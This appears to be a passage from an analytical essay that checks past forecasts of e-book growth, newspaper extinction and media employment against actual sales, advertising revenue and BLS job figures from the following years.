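At the 2011 growth rate, e-book sales would have reached about $30 billion in 2014, twice the size of the whole consumer-book market. Forecasters therefore had to decide how quickly growth would slow. The table applies some simple rules available in 2013. All except PwC's start from 2012 sales of $3.04 billion, and the shares are percentages of the $16.1 billion market that PwC expected.

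| Rule | E-book sales in 2017 | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Sales keep growing 44% a year | $19 billion | More than the whole market |
| PwC's forecast, about 20% a year | $8.2 billion | 51% |
| Sales rise by $0.93 billion every year, as in 2012 | $7.7 billion | 48% |
| The growth rate halves every year, its average pattern since 2009 | $4.5 billion | 28% |
| Sales stay at their 2012 level | $3.0 billion | 19% |
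| Actual | $2.05 billion | 13% |

PwC's forecast was close to the result of adding 2012's dollar increase again each year. It may have looked cautious because it assumed that growth would drop to less than half its latest rate. The most accurate rule was to assume no growth, but even that gave a figure almost 50% too high, and none of these rules allows sales to fall.

Early growth rates are a poor guide to where growth will stop. In the logistic curve, a standard model of how new products spread, the growth rate is r × (1 − s/K), where r is the starting rate, s is the current market share and K is the share at which growth ends. Suppose e-books have 1% of the market. Growth is at 95% of its starting rate if they will eventually reach 20%, and at 99% if they will reach 90%. A forecaster could not tell these cases apart in 2008. At a share of 16%, which e-books reached in 2011, growth would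 be at 20% of its starting rate in the first case and 82% in the second.

By 2013 the slowdown gave some indication of where e-books would level off. A rough fit of this curve to the growth from 2009 to 2012 puts the ceiling at about 23%, close to the actual peak. But the result depends heavily on the years included, since the figures up to 2010 alone suggest about 12%. Choosing this curve is also easier in hindsight. In 2013, Publishers Weekly concluded more modestly from the same sales figures that digital and print books could coexist.

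In November 2010, Forrester forecast that Americans would spend $2.81 billion on e-books in 2015, according to AFP's *US e-book sales near one billion dollars in 2010* (2010). Publishers Weekly's *Publishing Sales Dipped in 2015* reported that publishers' e-book revenue in 2015 was $2.84 billion. The two figures nearly match, but sales had already passed Forrester's figure in 2012 and were falling by 2015. The comparison is also inexact, because Forrester forecast consumers' spending, not publishers' revenue.

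### Self-published books on Amazon

The publishers' association includes estimates for publishers that don't report to it, but not for self-published e-books that have an Amazon identifier instead of an ISBN, the standard book number. Amazon does not release its sales figures. Its spokesperson told Publishers Weekly that Kindle book sales grew in 2017, with particular strength in independent publishing and its subscription service, Kindle Unlimited, neither of which the association's figures include.

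The best-known outside estimates came from Author Earnings, a website run by an anonymous analyst known as Data Guy. He worked from Amazon's sales rankings, with help from sales data that some bestselling authors volunteered, according to Jane Friedman's *The State of the Industry*. He estimated in one case that Americans spent $1.6 billion on e-books in six months, $950 million of it on books from traditional publishers, according to The New Publishing Standard. At that rate, they spent about $1.3 billion a year on other e-books. Adding that to the official figures for 2017 raises e-books' share from 13% to 19%.

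Author Earnings also estimated that traditional publishers' reports missed nearly half of all e-book spending, according to GeekWire's *Ebook sales are dying. Ebooks are insanely popular*. With the missing sales included, e-books would have earned about $4.1 billion in 2017, or 23% of the market, which is still half of the $8.2 billion PwC forecast. For e-books to match all other formats combined, the uncounted sales would have had to be nearly $12 billion.

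The forecast also fails if we count copies instead of dollars, which gives more weight to cheap self-published e-books. The market research firm NPD counted 162 million e-books sold by about 450 publishers in 2017. Author Earnings estimated that publishers' reports missed two-thirds of e-book purchases, so the total might have been around 490 million. American publishers sold almost 1.6 billion hardcovers and trade paperbacks that year, more than three times as many.

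Official figures show e-book sales falling by more than a third in the four years after 2013, but they leave out self-published books. Sales of those books grew over the same period, so total e-book sales probably fell much less and may have stayed level.

### Prices

Price is the explanation best supported by the sales figures. Amazon had pushed publishers to keep e-books at $9.99 or less, and its customers had got used to those prices. Under new contracts in 2014, the large publishers took back control of their e-book prices and raised many of them. Earls cites a journalist's account that the publishers thought this sacrifice was worth making to keep Amazon in check. Forrester had forecast in 2000 that book publishers would lose $1.5 billion because they could not control their products, but they had enough control over e-book prices to slow the switch from print.

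Sales then moved in a way consistent with this explanation. Traditional publishers' e-book sales fell 16% in 2016, while Author Earnings estimated that Amazon's total e-book sales rose 4%. Both groups of books were sold in the same shop to people with the same devices, so a general loss of interest in e-books can't explain the difference. Jonathan Stolper of Nielsen, which measures book sales, said that "the increase in price coincided with the decrease in sales". Amazon was also discounting printed books, and its print sales grew 15% that year. By 2018 it was selling a novel by Bill Clinton and James Patterson for $14.99 as an e-book and $12.38 in paperback, according to strategy+business's *Gutenberg's Revenge* (2018).

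Friedman's conclusion that there was "no room for argument any longer" about the cause goes too far. E-books' share of revenue had already slipped from 21.4% in 2013 to 19.3% in 2014, before the new prices could have had much effect. In 2015, children's and young adult e-book sales also fell 45.5%, partly because no new title matched *Frozen* or the *Divergent* series, and sales of adult colouring books, which people buy almost entirely on paper, rose from one million copies to 12 million. Higher prices probably caused much of the fall after 2014, but they can't explain why growth had nearly stopped by then.

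### Fiction and everything else

Most of the growth had come from adult fiction, which earned $1.8 billion of the $3.04 billion in e-book revenue in 2012. E-books had become the best-selling format in adult fiction by revenue in 2011, according to Printing Impressions' *BookStats 2012 Survey Finds eBooks Lead Adult Fiction Sales*. People who read several novels a month gain most from cheap books they can download immediately, and novels lose little on a plain grey screen.

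The forecast nearly came true for readers of genre fiction. By the end of 2017, according to Author Earnings, e-books made up 90% of romance purchases, and e-books and audiobooks together made up about 75% of science fiction and fantasy sales. The two formats accounted for 70% of all adult fiction sales, according to the summary in *49 Author Earnings Report* (2018). These figures overstate the digital share of the whole market because Author Earnings did not track physical bookshops. NPD, which did not count self-published books, found that 44% of adult fiction sales were digital.

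PwC knew about the split between genres. Its consultant Chris Lederer said in 2014 that romance and science fiction were ahead, and that he expected non-fiction, children's books and books with colour pictures to "start to catch up". The forecast depended on those categories catching up, and they didn't. In 2025 digital formats made up almost 29% of adult book sales but under 8% of children's. Romance readers turned out to be a separate market rather than early adopters whom everyone else would follow, so their habits were a poor guide to the whole market.

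### Preference for paper and the missing bundle

Many readers say they prefer paper. Between 2013 and 2015 the linguist Naomi Baron surveyed 429 university students in five countries, and 92% said they concentrated best in print. Deloitte's *Print is alive and well* (2015) describes a British survey in which 62% of people aged 16 to 24 preferred buying printed books, for reasons such as collecting them, their smell and wanting full bookshelves.

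Friedman argued that sales did not support any such explanation, and surveys do often overstate how much people will pay for what they say they like. But Baron also asked her students which format they would choose if print and digital cost the same, and 87% chose print for schoolwork and about four in five for pleasure. A reader with that preference buys an e-book only when it is cheaper, which helps explain why publishers lost so many sales when they raised e-book prices to near the price of a paperback.

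Books also never had an equivalent of the music subscription. Scribd charged $9 a month and Kindle Unlimited $10, about the same as a music service, but the five largest publishers kept their titles out. Early music subscriptions had failed to take off partly because their catalogues were incomplete, and book subscriptions never solved that problem. Even with a complete catalogue, a book subscription might not have sold as well as a music one. A listener can play hundreds of songs in a month, but someone who reads one book a month would pay about as much for a subscription as for that one e-book.

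This argument rests on comparison, since nobody has offered American readers a complete catalogue at such a price, but it fits the history of the three industries. Subscriptions made music and films on disc look expensive, while buying a printed book remained an ordinary way to get one. Independent bookshops in the US even recovered, growing 35% from 1,651 in 2009 to 2,227 in 2015.

### Forecasts that print would last

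Deloitte forecast that print would bring in more than 80% of book revenue worldwide in 2015 and about 75% in Britain. E-books had 17.3% of the American consumer market that year and were less popular in most other countries, so the worldwide forecast was very probably right. It was a much easier forecast than PwC's because it looked only one year ahead. Deloitte's reasoning was more useful than its figures. It pointed out that young adults had abandoned CDs, DVDs and printed newspapers but not printed books, and that a debut novel by the video blogger Zoella, whose fans were mostly teenagers, had sold 20 printed copies for every e-book.

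By 2018, PwC had changed its view. Its magazine, strategy+business, reported that the firm expected worldwide sales of printed books to grow by about 1% a year until 2022, while sales of physical music, films and video games would shrink. James DePonte, a PwC partner who had worked on its media forecasts for 20 years, still doubted that print would be in the same position in 30 years, a forecast that can't be checked until about 2048.

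### Audiobooks

While e-books declined, American sales of downloadable audiobooks rose 37.6% in 2015, to $552 million, and reached $820 million in 2017. By 2025 digital audio earned publishers $2.5 billion, more than the $2.2 billion from e-books. In 2014 PwC had grouped audio with print in a category it forecast to shrink by 6% a year.

Audiobooks seem to have replaced few printed books. People can listen while driving or cooking, when they cannot read. Jim Milliot of Publishers Weekly said in 2018 that publishers' fears of audiobooks replacing printed copies had not come true.

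Extrapolating from early growth would have overestimated audiobook sales too. Sales of downloadable audiobooks rose 28.8% in 2017, and at that rate they would have reached $6.2 billion in 2025, about two and a half times the actual figure. They grew 5.3% in 2025. E-books and digital audio together made up 21.5% of American consumer-book revenue that year, almost exactly the share e-books alone had in 2013.

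## Newspapers: forecasts of extinction by a given date

American newspapers were in decline long before anyone could read them online. Fortune (2016) cites a study in which their market penetration shrank by 1% to 2% a year from 1950, and their print circulation began to fall in 1987. Further decline was therefore easy to predict. Some forecasters also named the year when printed newspapers would disappear or stop mattering. The best-known dates are 2017, 2018 and 2043, though the man credited with the 2043 forecast said he had never made it.

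### Ballmer's ten years and a line to 2043

In June 2008 Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, told The Washington Post that in ten years all media would arrive over the internet and no newspapers or magazines would be delivered on paper. He added that his argument would hold whether it took eight years or 14.

According to Pew Research Center, American daily papers still had a weekday circulation of 28.6 million in 2018, including digital copies, and earned about $9.3 billion from print advertising. Print was still the main format for books, and most television came by cable or broadcast. Ballmer's forecast is unresolved after 18 years, so its minimum timing ratio is 1.8, or 1.3 if he is allowed the full 14 years. Like Microsoft's e-book timeline of 2000, it assumed that everybody would make a change because it was technically possible.

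The year 2043 comes from *The Vanishing Newspaper*, a 2004 book by Philip Meyer, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina. Meyer plotted survey figures for the share of American adults who read a newspaper every day, and a straight line through them reached zero in 2043. *The Economist* presented 2043 as the year newsprint would die in America, and many others repeated it. Meyer complained that people had treated an illustration as a prediction.

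He had a good case, because the date depends heavily on which years the line runs through, as Pew Research Center's weekday circulation figures show. Each row below joins the first and last figures of a period with a straight line and extends it to zero.

| Years used | Average yearly fall in circulation | Circulation reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2004 | 0.55 million | 2103 |
| 2004–2014 | 1.42 million | 2042 |
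| 2014–2022 | 2.43 million | 2031 |

The middle row comes close to 2043 only by coincidence, since Meyer used readers, not copies. A straight line is probably also the wrong shape. Circulation fell by about 8% a year from 2014 to 2022, and a steady percentage fall removes fewer copies each year and never reaches zero. The yearly loss shrank from 3.7 million copies in 2017 to 1.8 million in 2022. By 2025, daily circulation was just over 15 million (Bauder, 2025, *Some 50 million Americans live in places with either one or zero*). Even if the decline stayed linear, the line couldn't give the date of the last edition, because a publisher would stop printing well before the last reader left.

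### Dawson's timeline

In August 2010, the Australian futurist Ross Dawson forecast that Australian newspapers would be irrelevant by 2022. *Australia's newspapers will be irrelevant by 2022, claims media strategist* reports that he expected amateur journalism and social media to cause this. Two months later, Dawson (2010), in *Launch of Newspaper Extinction Timeline for every country in the world*, gave dates for nearly every country. He forecast that newspapers "in their current form" would become insignificant in the US in 2017, in the UK and Iceland in 2019, in Canada and Norway in 2020, and in Finland and Singapore in 2021. The dates for Germany, Japan and Argentina were 2030, 2031 and 2039. The last group, labelled 2040+, covered countries whose newspapers might last into the next century.

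The timeline's second page advertised his firm's workshops and strategy services. It also noted that news on paper would survive in various forms, a point most readers of the headlines missed.

In 2010, a couple of weeks after the launch, Dawson's *Further explanation and answers to 6 questions on the Newspaper Extinction Timeline* defined "insignificant" as mass-distributed news on paper earning less than 2% of media revenues. *Review of the Newspaper Extinction Timeline* (Dawson, 2017) instead gave the threshold as 2.5% of total advertising revenue. The 2017 test is much easier to check, because the 2010 test needs a figure for all media revenues, which depends on what counts as media. But the 2017 test leaves out what readers pay for their papers.

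He expected falling revenue to make printing unviable while many people still wanted a paper, because printing and delivering a newspaper costs a great deal however few copies it sells. He called trend extrapolation "dumb" because, he argued, newspaper economics would change abruptly as readers left.

His American date was nonetheless close to what a simple extrapolation would have given. Newspaper advertising revenue fell from $49.4 billion in 2005 to $25.8 billion in 2010, and a straight line through those two figures reaches zero around the start of 2016. But those five years included the recession, and revenue fell 27% in 2009 alone. From 2010 to 2017 it fell by about 6% a year, half the earlier rate. At the earlier rate, it would have been about $10.4 billion in 2017 instead of $16.5 billion.

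Dawson also expected companies to give tablets away "very soon", and high-quality digital paper to replace newsprint in many developed countries by 2020. Neither happened. Better and cheaper mobile phones, which were also on his list of causes, mattered far more. In a recent poll of Chicago-area news consumers, 40% said they got news on a smartphone "all the time" and 5% said the same of a printed newspaper, according to Metzger (2025), in *State of Local News Report*, an annual survey from Northwestern University's Medill journalism school.

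In December 2017 Dawson accepted that his American forecast was "definitely wrong". He thought his other early dates were also too early, but many of the later ones were too late. Newspaper advertising in China had reportedly fallen 40% in a year, and he had already said his dates for the United Arab Emirates (2028) and Saudi Arabia (2034) should be earlier. If he is right, his timeline exaggerated the differences between countries, because phones and social media spread to poorer countries faster than he had assumed.

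Dawson said he meant the dates to provoke newspaper executives into acting. Earl Wilkinson, who ran the International News Media Association, a publishers' body, suggested that managers take their country's date and work backwards from it. Dawson heard that some boards felt more urgency as a result, but that a South African media group used its country's distant date, 2037, as a reason to relax.

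### Countries whose dates have passed

Print advertising earned US newspapers about $11.4 billion in 2017, Pew Research Center estimates. Advertising was worth about 1.1% of GDP in Britain in 2019. At the same rate, US advertising would have been worth roughly $215 billion in 2017, and print newspapers would have taken about 5% of it, twice Dawson's threshold of 2.5%.

Print revenue then halved to about $5.1 billion by 2022. On the same rough basis, its share dropped below 2.5% in 2020 or 2021, during the pandemic. Dawson had allowed seven years for that drop, but it took 10 or 11, a timing ratio of 1.4 to 1.6. His forecast was wrong at its due date, but by much less than Ballmer's.

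British figures are better because they separate print from online advertising. National papers earned £1 billion from advertising in 2018, £318 million of it online, according to Tobitt (2020), in *Yearly ad spend decline on national newsbrands set to continue*. Regional papers earned £804 million, £228 million of it online, according to Adgully's *2018 UK advertising spend hits £23.6 bn following 9 years of growth* (2019). Print newspapers therefore had about 5% of the £23.6 billion UK advertising market a year before Dawson's date.

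Newspapers did not collapse when the forecast date arrived. Newsworks (2020), which represents the national papers, reported that they again earned £1 billion from advertising in 2019. That was about 4% of the £25.4 billion total UK ad spend reported in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *UK ad spend hit £25.36bn in 2019, but will fall to £21.13bn* (2020). If the nationals earned about a third of that £1 billion online, as in 2018, their print editions alone still took more than 2.5% of UK ad spend, before counting regional papers.

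In 2025, print editions of national and regional papers earned £519 million of the £46.7 billion spent on advertising, or 1.1% (Advertising Association, 2026). If print's share fell steadily each year from 2018, it dropped below 2.5% in 2022, though the pandemic may have brought that forward to 2021. The timing ratio is therefore 1.2 or 1.3, around the edge of the range that Fye and colleagues counted as a success. Print's share fell partly because total advertising nearly doubled. But print would have passed the test without that growth, because its 2025 revenue was 2.2% of the 2018 total.

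Sixteen other countries and territories had dates up to 2025. In 2017, Dawson expected newspapers in Canada and Norway to outlast their dates, and thought the dates for Finland, Singapore, Australia, Hong Kong and Denmark might still hold. These forecasts are harder to score because, as he complained, many newspaper companies do not report print revenue separately from digital. If the date for Australia was too early by as many years as those for Britain and the US, print there would fall below the threshold between 2024 and 2029 instead of in 2022.

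Newspapers in both countries kept printing after they passed the test. The test measures how much print matters to advertisers, and a paper that has lost most of its advertising can still survive on what its readers pay.

### How many newspapers closed

Two published counts of American newspapers from the same Medill report differ because one leaves out dailies, which Medill defines as papers that print at least three days a week. Bauder's figures for the Associated Press, which exclude dailies, show a fall from 7,325 papers in 2005 to 4,490 in 2025. The Courier-Herald's count of 5,428 remaining papers includes them.

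| Medill's count | 2005 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers printing fewer than three days a week | 7,325 | 4,490 | −39% |
| Dailies | 1,566 | 938 | −40% |
| All newspapers | 8,891 | 5,428 | −39% |

The figure of 938 dailies is the difference between the published totals for all papers (5,428) and non-dailies (4,490). Metzger's own chart has 937 dailies and 4,482 non-dailies, which makes no important difference. Mixing the two kinds of total does matter. Comparing 5,428 papers of all kinds with the earlier 7,325 non-dailies gives a fall of only 26%, while comparing 4,490 non-dailies with the earlier 8,891 papers of all kinds gives a fall of almost 50%. Medill's totals also omit monthlies, free advertising papers and specialist titles such as business journals, according to its Local News Initiative.

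About three-fifths of the papers therefore survived, but often in a reduced form. More than 80% of the "dailies" no longer print every day, and roughly a quarter print fewer than four days a week. Poynter reports that publishers cut print days to save money. The Star-Ledger, once New Jersey's largest paper, stopped printing in February 2025. If Dawson's "current form" meant a paper that arrives every morning, that form had become rare by 2025. His revenue test does not measure how often a paper prints, and he never made print days part of the forecast.

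Dawson thought in 2017 that small community papers, most of them weeklies, would outlast city dailies because their news is less urgent and local advertisers value their readers. Since 2005, the two groups have shrunk at almost the same rate. Nearly 70% of the lost papers were in mainly urban counties, where chains merged hundreds of suburban titles.

Lately the closures have spread to small independent owners, many of whom retired and found no buyer. Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 papers closed, or nearly three a week, up from about two, according to the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). Their owners faced falling revenue and a rise of almost 18% in the price of newsprint, partly because American mills had shut or switched to other products. By April 2026, only one American producer was left. This is close to the process Dawson described, in which lower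 demand raises the cost of printing until even papers that people still want to read close, but it became visible nine years after his date.

### How newspapers lost their advertising

The loss of readers does not fully explain why newspapers lost revenue. Daily circulation fell 11% between 1990 and 2000, while advertising revenue rose by half, from $32.3 billion to $48.7 billion. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism notes that revenue held up in the early days of the web, helped by advertising from the internet boom. Shops and employers that wanted to reach a whole city still had few alternatives to newspapers.

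The publishers' trade association, then called the Newspaper Association of America, broke its revenue figures down by type of advertising. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Type of advertising | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | Change, 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | 19.6 | 17.3 | 5.6 | −71% |
| Retail, mostly local shops | 21.4 | 22.2 | 12.9 | −40% |
| National brands | 7.7 | 7.9 | 4.2 | −45% |
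| Online | Not counted | 2.0 | 3.0 | |
| Total | 48.7 | 49.4 | 25.8 | −47% |

Newspapers' revenue from classified advertisements, the short notices for jobs, homes, cars and second-hand goods, fell first. It had dropped by $2.3 billion by 2005, while revenue from other kinds of advertising grew, and classified advertisements account for more than half of the fall in print advertising revenue over the decade. A searchable website works better than a printed column for these notices, because a reader can search for two-bedroom flats under a certain rent and the advertiser can remove the notice once the flat is taken. Such a website also needs no journalists. Job notices went to recruitment sites such as Monster, and much of the rest went to Craigslist, which let people post most notices free, so some of the revenue newspapers lost did not go to any other company.

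The recession made the fall steeper because employers, estate agents and car dealers all cut their advertising at once. But their ads did not return to print when the economy recovered.

Wilkinson recalled in 2010 that newspapers had received warnings in the 1990s that their classified advertising could disappear. Philip Evans and Thomas Wurster of the Boston Consulting Group gave one such warning in the Harvard Business Review in 1997, writing that classified notices were well suited to the internet. They estimated that these notices brought in about 40% of a typical paper's revenue for only a tenth of its costs, so losing them could bring down the rest of the business. The 40% was a little high for 2000, when classified notices brought in 40% of newspapers' advertising revenue but only about a third of their total revenue, which includes what readers paid. Evans and Wurster set no date,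 so their forecast has no timing ratio. But it is better than any of the forecasts of extinction, though far less famous, because it identified the right mechanism and the right part of the industry three years before classified revenue peaked.

Display advertising, the larger advertisements from shops and brands, followed. Newspapers won some of it online, but their share of American digital advertising fell from 16.4% in 2003 to 7.9% in 2013. Their digital revenue rose from $1.2 billion to $3.4 billion over that decade, while the whole market grew from $7.3 billion to $42.8 billion, according to Newsosaur's *The newspaper crisis, by the numbers* (2014).

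Most of the growth went to search engines and social networks, which could target advertisements by what people had just searched for, or by their age and location. TechCentral reports that newspapers fell badly behind in 2008, and cites a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that Facebook, Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL would take 47% of online display advertising in 2011 and 54% by 2014.

In *News by the ton*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans questions the common belief that newspapers' money simply moved to internet companies. Newspapers lost money partly because American advertising as a whole shrank as a share of GDP, first after the dot-com boom and again in the financial crisis. Television advertising's share of GDP fell by about 40%, though most people thought the internet had barely touched television. This matters more for why newspapers declined than for whether they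 did, since print still lost far more than any other medium.

### National papers and local papers

Newspapers' revenue from readers held up much better than their revenue from advertising. Pew Research Center estimates that circulation revenue was $10.7 billion in 2005 and $11.6 billion in 2022. After inflation, it fell by more than a quarter, while advertising revenue fell by 87%. Since 2020, readers have paid newspapers more than advertisers have. Marc Edge's book *Greatly Exaggerated*, which argues against the forecasts of newspapers' death, explains that publishers raised their prices and put their websites behind paywalls, and found that a good proportion of their online readers would pay. A forecaster who used Dawson's 2.5% test, which considers only advertising, would have missed this.

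Most of the growth in digital subscriptions went to a few national papers. The New York Times passed ten million subscribers in 2023, most of them digital-only. Pew Research Center's standard estimate, which leaves out most of these readers, shows total weekday circulation falling 8% in 2022, but it rose 12% that year if the Times's and The Wall Street Journal's own subscription figures are included. The adjusted total reaches 43 million, twice the standard estimate, but that level is unreliable because it is calculated by chaining together yearly growth rates from sources with different rules. The direction of the adjusted series is more informative. The industry's total number of subscribers may have been growing since 2020 while most papers were losing them.

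A national paper can spread the cost of its reporting over readers anywhere in the world. A paper in a town of 20,000 people has to cover the council and the schools for at most a few thousand households, and fewer than one in five Americans pays for news. Traffic to local papers' websites has also fallen 50%, according to Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026), a drop that coincides with the spread of AI summaries in search results. The Southern Illinoisan, which covers an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined, has three news reporters and prints three days a week. New digital outlets have mostly opened in cities and suburbs, and 238 American counties now have no local news source.

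*Decline of News-on-paper* (Dawson, 2017) quotes Mark Thompson, then chief executive of the Times, saying that print would probably "go away" once its economics no longer made sense, though he gave no year. Dick Tofel, a co-founder of the investigative news site ProPublica, expects that a recession would cause "an enormous number of failures very soon thereafter" among local papers, and that without one they would decline slowly. His forecast can't be scored until a recession comes, but unlike the forecasts of extinction, it is tied to a specific event that would trigger the closures.

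## Media jobs: official projections against what happened

Between 2005 and 2025, the number of American newspapers fell by 39% and the number of newspaper jobs fell by 79%. The average paper had about 44 jobs in 2005 and about 15 in 2025, so the decline in the number of papers understates the job losses. The job figures come from *Employment for Information*, a BLS series on FRED, the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

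BLS publishes ten-year projections for nearly 300 industries. Its projections for 2014 came out in November 2005, the year newspaper advertising peaked. They included separate figures for publishing, film and music, broadcasting, printing and internet services, all industries that there was reason to expect digital distribution would change.

### How BLS makes a projection

BLS projects employment in six steps. It projects the labour force, then the size of the economy, then what households, businesses, governments and foreign customers will buy. It converts those purchases into output for each industry, using tables of what industries buy from one another. It then estimates how many workers each industry will need to produce that output, and divides them among occupations according to the mix that employers report. If BLS overestimates publishers' output, it will therefore also overestimate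 how many reporters they will employ.

BLS assumes that the economy will be at about full employment in the final year of a projection. Some people will still be out of work because they are changing jobs or lack the skills employers want, but not because of a recession. BLS assumes this because nobody can tell ten years ahead whether a given year will fall in a recession, and because the main users of the projections are people choosing careers, who need to know which kinds of work will grow in the long run.

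For this reason BLS calls its figures projections, not forecasts. *Evaluation of BLS employment, labor force and macroeconomic projections* explains that a forecast tries to predict the actual outcome, while a projection depends on stated assumptions and long-run trends. BLS also assumes that technology will change at about its past pace, and warns that its methods are "not designed for extremely rapid structural change". The media industries went through both a deep recession and rapid change between 2004 and 2014, so they are a hard test of the projections.

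### Projected and actual jobs in 2014

The first two columns of figures below, in thousands of payroll jobs, come from Berman's *Industry output and employment projections to 2014* (2005). The actual figures come from a later BLS article, *Industry employment and output projections to 2024* (2015), except the broadcasting figure, which is an average of monthly BLS counts.

| Industry | 2004 | Projected for 2014 | Actual 2014 |
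|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper, magazine, book and directory publishers | 671.1 | 714.8 | 412.3 |
| Software publishers | 238.7 | 400.0 | 312.5 |
| All publishing | 909.8 | 1,114.8 | 724.8 |
| Broadcasting, including cable channels | 326.6 | 361.5 | 283 |
| Printing | 665.0 | 600.1 | 452.7 |
| Making discs and tapes | 47.1 | 47.0 | 18.9 |
| Whole information sector | 3,138.3 | 3,502.1 | 2,739.7 |

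BLS was right that software publishers would grow and printers would shrink, but it overestimated employment in every industry in the table. It expected print publishers to add 44,000 jobs, but they lost 259,000. Printers lost 212,000 jobs, more than three times the projected loss. BLS expected broadcasters to gain 35,000 jobs, but they lost about 44,000. Nearly all of that loss was at radio stations and cable channels, while employment at television stations barely changed.

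The most surprising projection is the one for disc and tape makers. BLS expected them to keep all their jobs and raise output by about 3% a year, although CD sales had been falling since 2000 and Forrester had forecast in 2003 that DVD and tape revenue would soon fall too. The industry lost 60% of its jobs.

The projection for film and sound recording is harder to check. BLS expected employment to grow by 16%, from 389,000 jobs to 451,000. Combined employment at film production companies and cinemas, which had about 86% of those jobs in 2004, grew by only 1%. Production gained about 13,000 jobs and cinemas lost 8,000. The projection was therefore almost certainly much too high.

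BLS also expected "internet and other information services" to grow from 470,300 jobs to 599,900. It later changed its industry categories, so this group has no exact counterpart in 2014. Internet publishing, which was only part of the group, grew from about 66,000 jobs to 163,000. That is three-quarters of the increase BLS had projected for the whole group, so BLS was right about the direction and may have been too cautious about the size.

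### Where the publishing projection went wrong

Most of the error for print publishers seems to have come from the output projection. After inflation, their output had grown by 9% between 1994 and 2004, and Berman projected 36% for the following decade. BLS also expected output per job to rise by 28%. With that productivity gain and another decade of 9% output growth, publishers would have needed about 575,000 workers in 2014, a fall of 14% instead of the projected rise of 7%.

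Print publishers lost 83,000 jobs between 1994 and 2004. A naive forecast of the same loss again would have got the direction right and predicted 588,000 jobs, which is 43% above the actual figure. The official projection was 73% too high.

Newspapers, the largest employers in the group, had cut jobs every year since 2000. BLS assumed full employment in its projections, so it may have treated some of those cuts as a temporary result of the 2001 recession. If so, the assumption made it harder to notice a decline that began in the recession and continued after it.

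### Recession or technology

The 2007–09 recession makes the errors hard to interpret. In its 2015 evaluation of earlier projections, BLS said it was difficult to tell which errors came from the business cycle and which would last. Comparing the information sector with all nonfarm payroll jobs gives a rough answer. BLS projected 150.9 million nonfarm payroll jobs for 2014, 8% more than the actual 139.7 million. Its projection for the information sector, which includes publishing, film, broadcasting, telecommunications and internet services, was 28% too high.

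If the information sector had fallen short of its projection only as much as the whole economy did, it would have had about 3.24 million jobs in 2014, but it had 2.73 million. By this estimate, the economy-wide shortfall explains a third of the error, and something specific to the sector explains the rest. For print publishers, the economy-wide shortfall explains only about a sixth of the error.

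The extra error might not have come from technology, though, because recessions hit some industries harder than others. The projection for construction was 26% too high, almost as far off as the one for information, because the housing market collapsed. Newspapers were also exposed to the recession through their advertising.

Later employment figures are better evidence. According to BLS, construction employment recovered from 6.2 million in 2014 to 8.2 million in 2024, more than the agency had originally projected for 2014. Newspapers, meanwhile, kept losing jobs. The rates below are calculated from FRED's yearly figures, which include self-employed workers and so are usually slightly higher than payroll counts.

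| Period | State of the economy | Newspaper jobs at start and end | Average yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | Short recession, then growth | 459,000 to 397,200 | −3.6% |
| 2004–2007 | Growth | 397,200 to 363,700 | −2.9% |
| 2007–2010 | Deep recession | 363,700 to 266,600 | −9.8% |
| 2010–2014 | Slow recovery | 266,600 to 210,900 | −5.7% |
| 2014–2019 | Growth | 210,900 to 145,000 | −7.2% |
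| 2019–2025 | Pandemic, then growth | 145,000 to 82,200 | −9.0% |

The recession clearly made the losses worse. If newspapers had kept losing jobs at the 2004–07 rate, they would have had about 296,000 jobs in 2014, 85,000 more than they did. They lost 186,000 jobs between 2004 and 2014, so the recession explains at most about 45% of the loss. Its real share is probably smaller, because newspapers lost jobs much faster in the healthy economy of 2014–19 than before the recession. The recession could not have been the main cause of those later losses, although the advertising newspapers lost because of it did not return to print.

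*Industry employment and output projections to 2024* attributes much of the information sector's job loss to technology that needs fewer workers, including the move of newspapers and phone books from print to the web. It also cites the switch from landlines to mobile phones, so part of the loss had nothing to do with media. Print publishers accounted for about two-thirds of the sector's net job loss between 2004 and 2014.

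### The industries that grew

Between January 1990 and March 2016, newspapers lost 272,000 jobs, while two other media industries together added 317,000. According to BLS, film and video production grew from about 92,000 jobs to 239,000, and internet publishing and broadcasting grew from about 29,000 to 198,000.

How far job gains made up for losses across the media depends on the starting year. BLS published monthly figures for 11 media industries, including magazines, books, radio, television and cinemas. Together they had 1.28 million jobs in January 1990 and 1.23 million in March 2016, a fall of 4%. But they had 1.53 million in January 2000, and the fall from then is 20%. Media employment grew in the 1990s, when jobs in film production nearly doubled and newspapers lost few jobs. A comparison that starts in 1990 therefore offsets the losses of the digital period with gains that mostly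 came before it. These totals leave out printing and sound recording, and adding printing would make the fall larger.

Internet publishing was still adding jobs later in 2016, reaching 206,000 in September. BLS groups these publishers with web search portals, so the figure includes staff at companies that competed with newspapers for advertising and employed few or no reporters. Between early 2001 and late 2016, the number of newspaper workplaces fell by 18% and newspaper jobs by 58%, which again shows that newspapers lost staff much faster than they closed.

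More recent figures show the same split inside publishing. Total employment in publishing, excluding internet publishing, was 954,900 in 2004, 752,900 in 2014 and 884,500 in 2025, according to FRED. The total recovered most of its loss after 2014, but newspapers lost another 129,000 jobs while employment in the rest of the group grew by 48%. Software publishers, the part of the group that BLS had expected to grow, probably account for most of that growth, since magazine publishing was shrinking too.

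*The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* (2026) reports a preliminary count of 78,800 newspaper payroll jobs in December 2025, 6,900 fewer than a year earlier. Early in 2026 The Washington Post laid off more than 300 journalists.

### How BLS scored itself

BLS's scores for all occupations look better than its results for media. According to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2004–14, BLS was right 82% of the time about whether an occupation would grow or shrink, but only 58% of the time about which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole. The second measure is more useful to someone choosing a career, and random guessing would often score nearly as well on it.

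BLS projected that occupations would grow by 13.0% on average, but they grew by 3.4%. It attributes the gap to the recession, from which employment had not yet recovered in 2014. To keep this overall error from hiding the others, BLS also compares projected and actual shares of employment. If it projects that an occupation will have 1.2% of all jobs and the actual figure is 1.5%, the error is 0.3 percentage points. BLS adds up these errors across occupations. Its naive forecast assumes that every occupation keeps its starting share.

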